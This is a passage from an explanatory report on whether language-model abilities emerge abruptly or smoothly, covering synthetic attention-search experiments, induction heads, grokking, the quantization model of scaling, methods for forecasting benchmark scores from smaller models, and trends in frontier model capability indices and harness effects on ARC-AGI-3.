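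Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two artificial tasks where they did know it. In one, the network receives a row of 16 random bits and must produce 16 output bits. Each output bit indicates whether three particular input positions, which stay fixed throughout training, contain an odd or even number of ones. A head has the right pattern for an output when it puts its attention weight on those three positions.

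A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned this task in steps. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped as the network learned one more output bit. The team examined one of these drops and found that two heads had shifted at the same time from roughly even attention to focusing on the correct positions. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the flat stretches disappeared and the network learned almost at once. In a harder version, each output depended on 8 of the 16 bits. Ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the bonus finished in fewer than 1,000. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose 8. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* suggests that the network in effect searches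 among possible patterns and takes longer when there are more of them.

The other task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The network had to work out from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. The attention pattern is simple, since only three nearby cells in the previous row matter, but longer rows made it much harder to find. With 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the initial flat stretch lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

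On both tasks, networks with more attention heads reached a lower loss. The team proposes that each head searches separately, so extra heads raise the chance that one finds the pattern. This could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably, but the team varied the number of heads only on the artificial tasks.

Architecture mattered too. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned but fixed way of mixing information between positions, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automata. Adding layers to the transformer either made no difference on the bit task or made learning much worse. The training data can also change the timing. When the team trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before ordinary text, the models tended to complete repeated words earlier but showed no consistent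 gain on numbered lists. This comparison used only four seeds.

### Earlier cases and hidden progress

Researchers had linked sudden improvements to particular attention patterns before. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced the ability to continue a repeated sequence to attention heads called induction heads. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to produce that token again. These heads formed within a short stretch of training, and the model's ability to learn from earlier text in its prompt jumped at the same time.

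The timing of this jump turns out to be fairly predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits it with the formula

U = e^13.54 × B^(−0.470) × C^(−0.589)

U is the number of training updates before induction heads emerge, B is the number of text passages in each update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. The exponents are averages over three random seeds, and the formula accounts for about 97% of the variation in timing. Doubling B cuts U by about 28%, and doubling C cuts it by about 34%. An ability can therefore appear abruptly during training at a predictable time.

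According to this formula, the jump comes earlier when passages are longer, whereas longer rows delayed learning on the cellular automata. This may be because a longer passage of ordinary text contains more repetition, which gives the network more practice at this skill. Baherwani and colleagues warn that induction heads may behave differently from the patterns in their artificial tasks, because the relevant position depends on what the text contains.

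In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues reported a similar event in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. During a brief drop in the loss, some attention heads began to connect grammatically related words. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) cites this as a case where one breakthrough depends on an earlier one. It also cites evidence that feeding a model noisy data during such a transition, or changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), can make the model considerably worse at later tasks.

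Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022, is different because the training loss is already low when accuracy on unseen examples jumps. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had grokked modular addition. They found that it represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them with trigonometric identities. To measure partial progress, they removed everything from the network's output except the components at those frequencies and checked how well the remainder did the task. That remainder improved gradually, starting well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came as the network shed the part of its solution that relied on memorising the training examples.

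Gradual preparation can also precede a jump when there is no memorising. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that see each training example only once and at first do badly on both old and new examples. They slowly build internal features that have little effect on the loss, then suddenly master the whole task.

In the Pythia models, the attention patterns changed at about the same time as the answers, but this doesn't rule out slower preparation elsewhere in the network. Nanda and colleagues could detect such preparation in their own network only because they had already worked out how the finished network did addition, and nobody has such a complete account of a large language model.

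### How many small jumps make a smooth loss curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically how skills that a network learns abruptly, but at different times, can add up to a smooth scaling law. They call these skills quanta. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most widely useful skills first.

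The derivation starts by ranking the skills from most to least used. Michaud and colleagues assume that the share of predictions that need skill number k follows a power law:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the network has learned the skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

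L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the network still lacks. For large n it is close to n^(−α) / (αζ), so

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (αζ) × n^(−α)

The loss therefore falls towards a floor as a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, so the loss follows the same power law in both.

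The curve looks smooth because each jump is small compared with what remains. Learning the nth skill removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. If α is 0.4, the tenth skill removes about 4% and the thousandth about 0.04%. Nobody would notice the thousandth jump on a chart of total loss, but the score on a test that depends entirely on that skill could go from zero to perfect.

The model also explains why task curves have different shapes. Performance will improve sharply on a task that needs one skill, or several with similar ranks, and gradually on a task that draws on skills spread widely through the ranking.

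### Which parts have been tested

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on a dataset built to match it. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to classify whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits identified the subtask, and the subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. As the researchers increased the network's width, the amount of data or the length of training, the loss on each subtask dropped sharply at its own point, while the average loss fell smoothly.

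The exponents matched less well. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the loss should have fallen with training steps at an exponent of about 0.29, but the team measured 0.45, so the network learned rare subtasks faster than the theory predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the assumption about learning time holds only for the simplest form of gradient descent, and offers a "Domino" model in which the network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. With the same frequencies, that model would give an exponent of 0.4, closer to the measured value.

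Another simplification is that the skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this leaves out how skills build on one another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) try to fix this in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their version, the network next learns the available skill with the highest ratio of usefulness to difficulty, and difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For example, a network may learn to compute the eighth power of a number much more easily if it first learns squaring and then applies it three times.

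They trained networks on 64 subtasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical subtask, and the network generally learned the more frequent subtasks earlier. They then tried subtasks that built on others. The network learned the basic subtasks first when the advanced ones appeared about as often, but when the advanced ones appeared five times as often, it mostly learned those first, apparently by a more direct route. The order of learning depends on the mix of training data as well as on the tasks.

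The team also trained a transformer to write numbers in English words, and reconstructed 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints. A simplified model built from these skills agreed with the original on 84.7% of predictions. But number names follow a short, known set of rules, and Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested their approach on natural language.

The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which the team attributes to those tokens requiring more than one skill to predict. This explanation is hard to refute, because enough small jumps can reproduce any smooth curve. The team acknowledges that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual from the start, and says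 its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

They also tried to check the power law by counting how often a small language model used each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On their artificial dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1, so the agreement for language is only weak support for the power law.

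Kangaslahti and colleagues look for several skills behind a single prediction by splitting the change in loss on each example into parts that correspond to different directions in which the network's weights move. They then group examples whose parts change at the same time. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, and grouping the split curves also revealed when the model learned to carry. They also report interpretable breakthroughs in a model trained on English text. These results support the idea that smooth curves hide some abrupt changes, but a method designed to find such changes can't show that all learning consists of them.

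For their language results, Michaud and colleagues used one model per size, and they note that a sharp drop for a particular token might be noise that would disappear in an average over several seeds. Baherwani and colleagues later tested one of the skills from that study, continuing a numbered list, with ten seeds per size. Individual runs still learned it abruptly, but at different times, so an average over the seeds would rise more gradually than any single run.

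## Can the arrival of an ability be predicted from smaller models?

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They usually start by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to the models' losses and extending it to the large model's compute. They then convert the predicted loss into a test score, using a curve fitted to the losses and scores of models already tested. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores, which makes loss useful for predicting them.

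The curve in the second step is often S-shaped, since scores start near the guessing level, climb and then level off. Take the model from the first section, whose loss should fall from 2.19 to 2.04 with ten times the compute. Suppose that scores on some test follow the formula

score = 1 / (1 + 3^((loss − 2.04) / 0.03))

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.19 | 0.4% |
| 2.10 | 10% |
| 2.07 | 25% |
| 2.04 | 50% |
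| 2.01 | 75% |
| 1.98 | 90% |

The forecaster predicts a loss of 2.04 and therefore a score of 50%. If the loss turns out to be 2.07, an error of 1.5%, the score is only 25%. At a loss of 2.19, where the curve is nearly flat, an error of the same size would change the score by less than one percentage point. But the forecast of when the ability arrives is off by less than one doubling of compute, because under the same scaling law, about 1.7 times as much compute would bring the loss from 2.07 down to 2.04.

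Errors in the predicted loss come from badly tuned small models, differences between random seeds and the choice of formula. The second step can fail even when the predicted loss is exactly right. If every small model scores at the guessing level, as happened above a loss of about 2.2 in Du and colleagues' experiments, almost any S-curve fits. For example, in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-curve directly to the sizes and scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. Models with nearly identical losses can also perform quite differently on tests, according to evidence cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

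### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company registered before training had finished. It concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI skipped the loss and related compute directly to the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over a group of problems. All-or-nothing scoring implies the same form for three-digit addition.

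OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI calls its prediction for the third-easiest group very accurate but gives no numerical error. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

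OpenAI committed to its numbers in advance, so this is strong evidence that developers can sometimes predict a practical skill across a thousandfold increase in compute. But OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate on each problem, not the percentage of problems solved. In that average, a rise from 1% to 10% on one problem counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100% on another, while in the percentage solved the second rise counts ten times as much.

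The method also needs small models that sometimes succeed. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, researchers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The formula can't be used to forecast success on problems that no small model ever solves, which are the ones where a large model's success would be most surprising.

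Extending a trend from smaller models can also get the direction of change wrong. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

Meta used the two-step method to forecast the performance of its Llama 3 models. According to Lourie and colleagues, it linked compute to scores through a loss specific to each task, rather than the loss on general text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta used forecasts from small models to help choose its mixture of training data. Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture, predicted how a large model would perform on it, and then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture to check its scores. It did this before committing to a flagship model with 405 billion parameters. Choosing between mixtures is easier than predicting a score, because forecasts that are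 all ten points too low still rank the mixtures correctly.

### Getting useful signals from weak models

Researchers who can't afford to train their own series of models can study public ones, as Ruan and colleagues (2024) did in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they used principal component analysis to compress many test scores into a few combined scores that capture most of the differences between models. They then used these combined scores instead of model size in a scaling law to predict performance on a new task.

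Kearns objects that the main combined score is largely a stand-in for model size, because size explains so much of the variation between models. His own statistical model, which treats size as one influence on ability and allows for measurement error in the tests, predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately. A stand-in for size may still be useful when model families differ in training data or design, but it gives little help in predicting an ability that only one of two equally large models has.

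Another approach is to make the test easier until small models score above zero. Charlie Snell and colleagues did this in 2024 by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Snell's team fine-tuned a family of models on varying amounts of task data and fitted a law that included the amount of data as a variable. Setting that amount to zero then predicts how larger models will perform without fine-tuning.

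Van Adrichem's team used hints instead. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or let a stronger model influence each token that the small model wrote. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

score = max(F, S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) × σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃))

H is the strength of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. F is a floor, S₀ and S₁ set the bottom and top of the curve, the three β values are constants, and the logarithm is to base 10. Compute and hints enter the same sum, so a stronger hint moves a model along the curve just as extra compute would. If β₂ is twice β₁, one unit of hint has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. The forecaster can therefore fit the curve using small models that score zero without hints, then set H to zero to predict the score on the ordinary test.

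The team tried this on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with the Delphi series of models. They used models trained with up to 10^20 operations to predict the score of one trained with a thousand times as much compute, and came within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when the team added models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across five combinations of model family and test, hints given in the prompt or through a stronger model cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

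These results suggest that models scoring zero can still be improving regularly enough to support a forecast. However, the largest Delphi model already existed, so the researchers could have chosen their formula knowing the result it was meant to predict. Chance variation between runs also affected accuracy. The stronger-model method's average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with three random seeds for each amount of compute below the largest, but 10.2 points with only the original runs. Hints also require worked solutions, which limits the method to problems that somebody can already solve.

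### Tests that resist prediction

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, with the rest going to other options and to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 30% and 32%. The probability of the correct answer has tripled, but the model now gets the question wrong. Even an accurate forecast of the correct answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict which option the model will choose.

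Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often the second step works. They looked at 46 tests from an earlier study for the pattern that most such forecasts assume, a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tests, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the others, scores jumped, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

The 39% applies to one collection of models and tests, and requiring a straight-line pattern is a strict standard. Scores that jump may still follow an S-curve, although the curve is hard to predict from its flat part. Some apparent failures come from the choice of models. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the models it tested had similar losses. Another study, whose models had a wider range of losses, found a clearer trend.

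Small choices also changed the results, which is more worrying for forecasters. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when researchers measured loss on C4 text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

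Predictions are unreliable partly because the small models are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. Their main finding was that scaling laws hold even for models this small, but only if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings, such as the step size. With 4 or 16 randomly chosen combinations of settings at each model size, the team could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

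Long extrapolations are risky even when the models are well tuned. When the team fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. This uncertainty affected a comparison between two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. The pre-norm design did better at the sizes the team tested. In the extrapolated curves, the other design eventually did better if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

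The same paper argues that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. Results on several easy tests were consistent with this. A developer can therefore use small models to learn which design will reach a given loss with less compute, but still not know what a model at that loss will be able to do.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

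Developers now train many language models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the results with another S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness.

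The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run closely followed it. Three shorter runs put the margin of error on the curve's ceiling at about 0.02, or two percentage points. The fits also identified methods that did better early in training but had lower ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

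Predicting the second half of a run from the first is much easier than predicting a larger model from a smaller one. If B is 2, close to the value the team found for its preferred method, a run has made 80% of its eventual gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Once the curve has visibly begun to flatten, the result of doubling the compute again is unlikely to be far from the prediction. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

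In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted later scores well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They fitted both the S-curve and a steady-gain formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200, so the early data could not show which would forecast better. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady-gain formula, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

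Two other studies come closer to prediction across scales. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relationship becomes more consistent as the amount grows. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines programs that learn to act in simulated environments, including the game Craftax. Its scaling laws predicted the performance of training runs with up to a hundred times more compute. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, were much easier to predict than the average reward per game.

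### Conditions under which prediction has worked

Successful forecasts have mostly extended a trend already visible in small models. Those models could sometimes do the task, or researchers gave them enough help to make their progress measurable. The small and large models also shared a training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that test accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under such controlled conditions, although accuracy is generally noisier than loss.

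Forecasters also did better when they didn't fit the same formula to every test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the records of many public models to learn how scores tend to develop. It predicted a model's later accuracy on 66 tests from the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves, but its errors could still be large on the few tests where scores jump.

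Signals inside a network can give warning of an ability even when scores do not. The formula for induction heads in the previous section predicts the same timing for every random seed, but *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an earlier internal change to predict when the heads will form in a particular run. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.977, and the typical warning came 975 training steps ahead. A rule based on loss had an equally high correlation but gave only 50 steps' notice. The internal-change method raised no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had prevented from acquiring the ability.

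*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar success across models. It fitted a timing rule to five Pythia models and fixed the constants before measuring six others. All six predictions fell within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. Both results concern induction heads, which researchers already knew how to detect. For an ability that no model has yet shown, nobody knows which internal change to look for.

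## Have the strongest AI systems improved in jumps?

The strongest AI systems that companies release are rarely trained in the same way. Each new one may differ from the last in size, data, training method and surrounding software, and developers disclose little about any of these. Their published test scores can show how fast AI has improved, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused a particular gain.

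### Putting different tests on one scale

No single benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) covers the whole period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

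score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

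The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force the index to rise steadily over time. But because the index combines many tests, a jump in one skill would barely move it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's original task set, the time horizon was 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that a gain of 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon.

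### How a benchmark can fill up in about a year

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.3, and the best model's ability rises by 15 points a year. The rows below are then four months apart.

| Ability of the best model | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 135 | 1% |
| 140 | 5% |
| 145 | 18% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 155 | 82% |
| 160 | 95% |
| 165 | 99% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each step, but the score gains 4 points in the first and 32 in the third. Someone who checked only at 140 and then a year later at 155 would see a rise from 5% to 82%.

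Going from 10% to 90% takes (2 × ln 9) / a points of ability, where a is the slope. With a slope of 0.3, that is about 14.6 points, or roughly a year at 15 points a year. Real slopes vary a lot. Epoch gives 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. At the same rate of progress, the rise would take about 17 months on ARC-AGI and more than three and a half years on WeirdML.

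FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much of a real rise in scores this can explain. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports a score of 32% on the benchmark's corrected version for that model, which was released in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for its new model in September 2026, and the best score has since reached 100%. Epoch's trend line for the index rose by about 10 points between the two releases. A rise from 32% to 98% over 10 points needs a slope of about 0.45, which is steep. But scores this close to 100% are a poor guide to the slope, and a final score of 95% would need a slope of only 0.36. Steady general progress could therefore account for most of the rise, although we are choosing the slope after seeing the result.

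The formula explains differences between individual models less well. Claude Opus 4.5 scores one point higher on the index than GPT-5 Pro, but it solved 5% of Tier 4 problems while GPT-5 Pro solved 20%. A sharp rise in the best score on one test may simply mean that a developer that is strong in that area has released a new model.

### Did reasoning models cause a break?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what developers call reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more successful.

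Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up around this time. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated the test with more data. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

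Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 index points a year, compared with 6 on the older trend. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the older one, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024. It found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. The 90% range for the date ended in August 2024, before any reasoning model was released. But this analysis required the two lines to meet, so it could not have found a jump. The two lines in the September 2026 analysis did not have to meet, and if we extend them, they cross in early February 2024. A jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress can therefore look like a bend several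 months earlier.

That doesn't remove the doubt about reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that several models without built-in reasoning were already improving at the faster rate. Scores on the index support this. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. After another year, GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, reached 137.6. The older rate of 6 points a year therefore averages one year of almost no progress and one with a gain of 11 points.

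The first reasoning models weren't far ahead either. In September 2024, the upper limit of the non-reasoning trend was about 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. METR gave o1-preview a time horizon of 22 minutes, and a month later an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The full o1 model departed more clearly from the non-reasoning trend that December, scoring 142.7 when the upper limit was about 139.

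So there is strong evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, but weaker evidence of a sudden break in September. The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

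After o1, the index shows no comparable jump up to June 2026, and no new record in that period beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. The top score later reached 173, above the 168 that Epoch's trend line gives for mid-November but within its 90% range of 164 to 174. Some of that difference may come from revisions. GPT-5.2's score rose from 153 to 155 between the two pages, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November.

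### Separating scale from other causes

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to a controlled comparison. The company made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 18% more training compute in total than V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the index, about a year's progress at the older rate, although the two came out less than a month apart. On METR's tasks the gain was less certain, from 18 to 27 minutes with widely overlapping margins of error.

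A larger network can't explain R1's gain, because the two models are the same size. The gain could come from R1's new kind of training, the extra computation it does for each answer, or both. Epoch notes that these changes arrived across the industry within a few months of each other, so industry-wide trends can't separate their effects.

Other comparisons show large gains without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a time horizon of 42 minutes, nearly eight times GPT-4's, with less than a quarter of GPT-4's estimated compute. xAI's Grok 4 had a shorter horizon than GPT-5, although Epoch AI estimates that it used about seven and a half times as much compute. From a statistical analysis of leading models, Epoch also estimates that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year.

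GPT-4 is a better candidate for a jump from scale. Epoch AI estimates that it took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and it scored about 7 index points above GPT-3.5, the previous best model in Epoch's data. Epoch also finds that it kept the lead for roughly a year, longer than any model since. But it came out a year after GPT-3.5, and 7 points a year is slightly below the average rate for that period, so the gain may reflect a year of ordinary progress released all at once. Without models of intermediate size trained in the same way, we can't tell whether ability rose abruptly with compute.

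The compute figures are also rough, because the leading developers don't publish them. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, and its table has no estimate for many other models, including o1 and o3.

The same problem affects a more recent possible jump. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two new models had exceeded its earlier trends on cyber tasks. Progress in the field may have sped up, but this result doesn't show whether size, training or run-time computation was responsible, and all-or-nothing scoring can make a modest gain look large.

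### One model, two scores

Changes in test software can also look like jumps in ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goals. People can solve all of them. A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game state, passes on its moves and controls its memory.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does.

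| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All these scores come from one model, so neither its size nor its training can explain the differences. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort barely affected the score. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, that increase would correspond to about 12 points of ability, or ten months of progress at 15 points a year.

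Press reports confused the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of two harness changes, retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a vendor's report on its own product, claims that the company's harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% on the leaderboard to 99.95%.

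The harness doesn't explain everything, because Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% under the same conditions. With a slope of 0.3, that gap would correspond to about 10 points of ability. Sol came out in July and Astra in September, and two months of steady progress would add only 2 or 3 points. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". But general ability predicts scores on this test poorly. Sol and Opus 5 are only half a point apart on Epoch's index, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol.

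ARC Prize's account of how models play suggests one reason for such large differences. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually needs about as few moves as a person, so a modest improvement at finding the rules could turn many failures into near-perfect games. It is not known whether Astra improved at this because it was larger. OpenAI credits research on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models act as people intend) but doesn't say how much each contributed.

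### Gaps in the record

METR's time horizons would be the natural way to detect a recent jump in performance on long tasks, but they have become hard to measure. On the original task set, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a sudden gain beyond that point could look the same as a gradual one.

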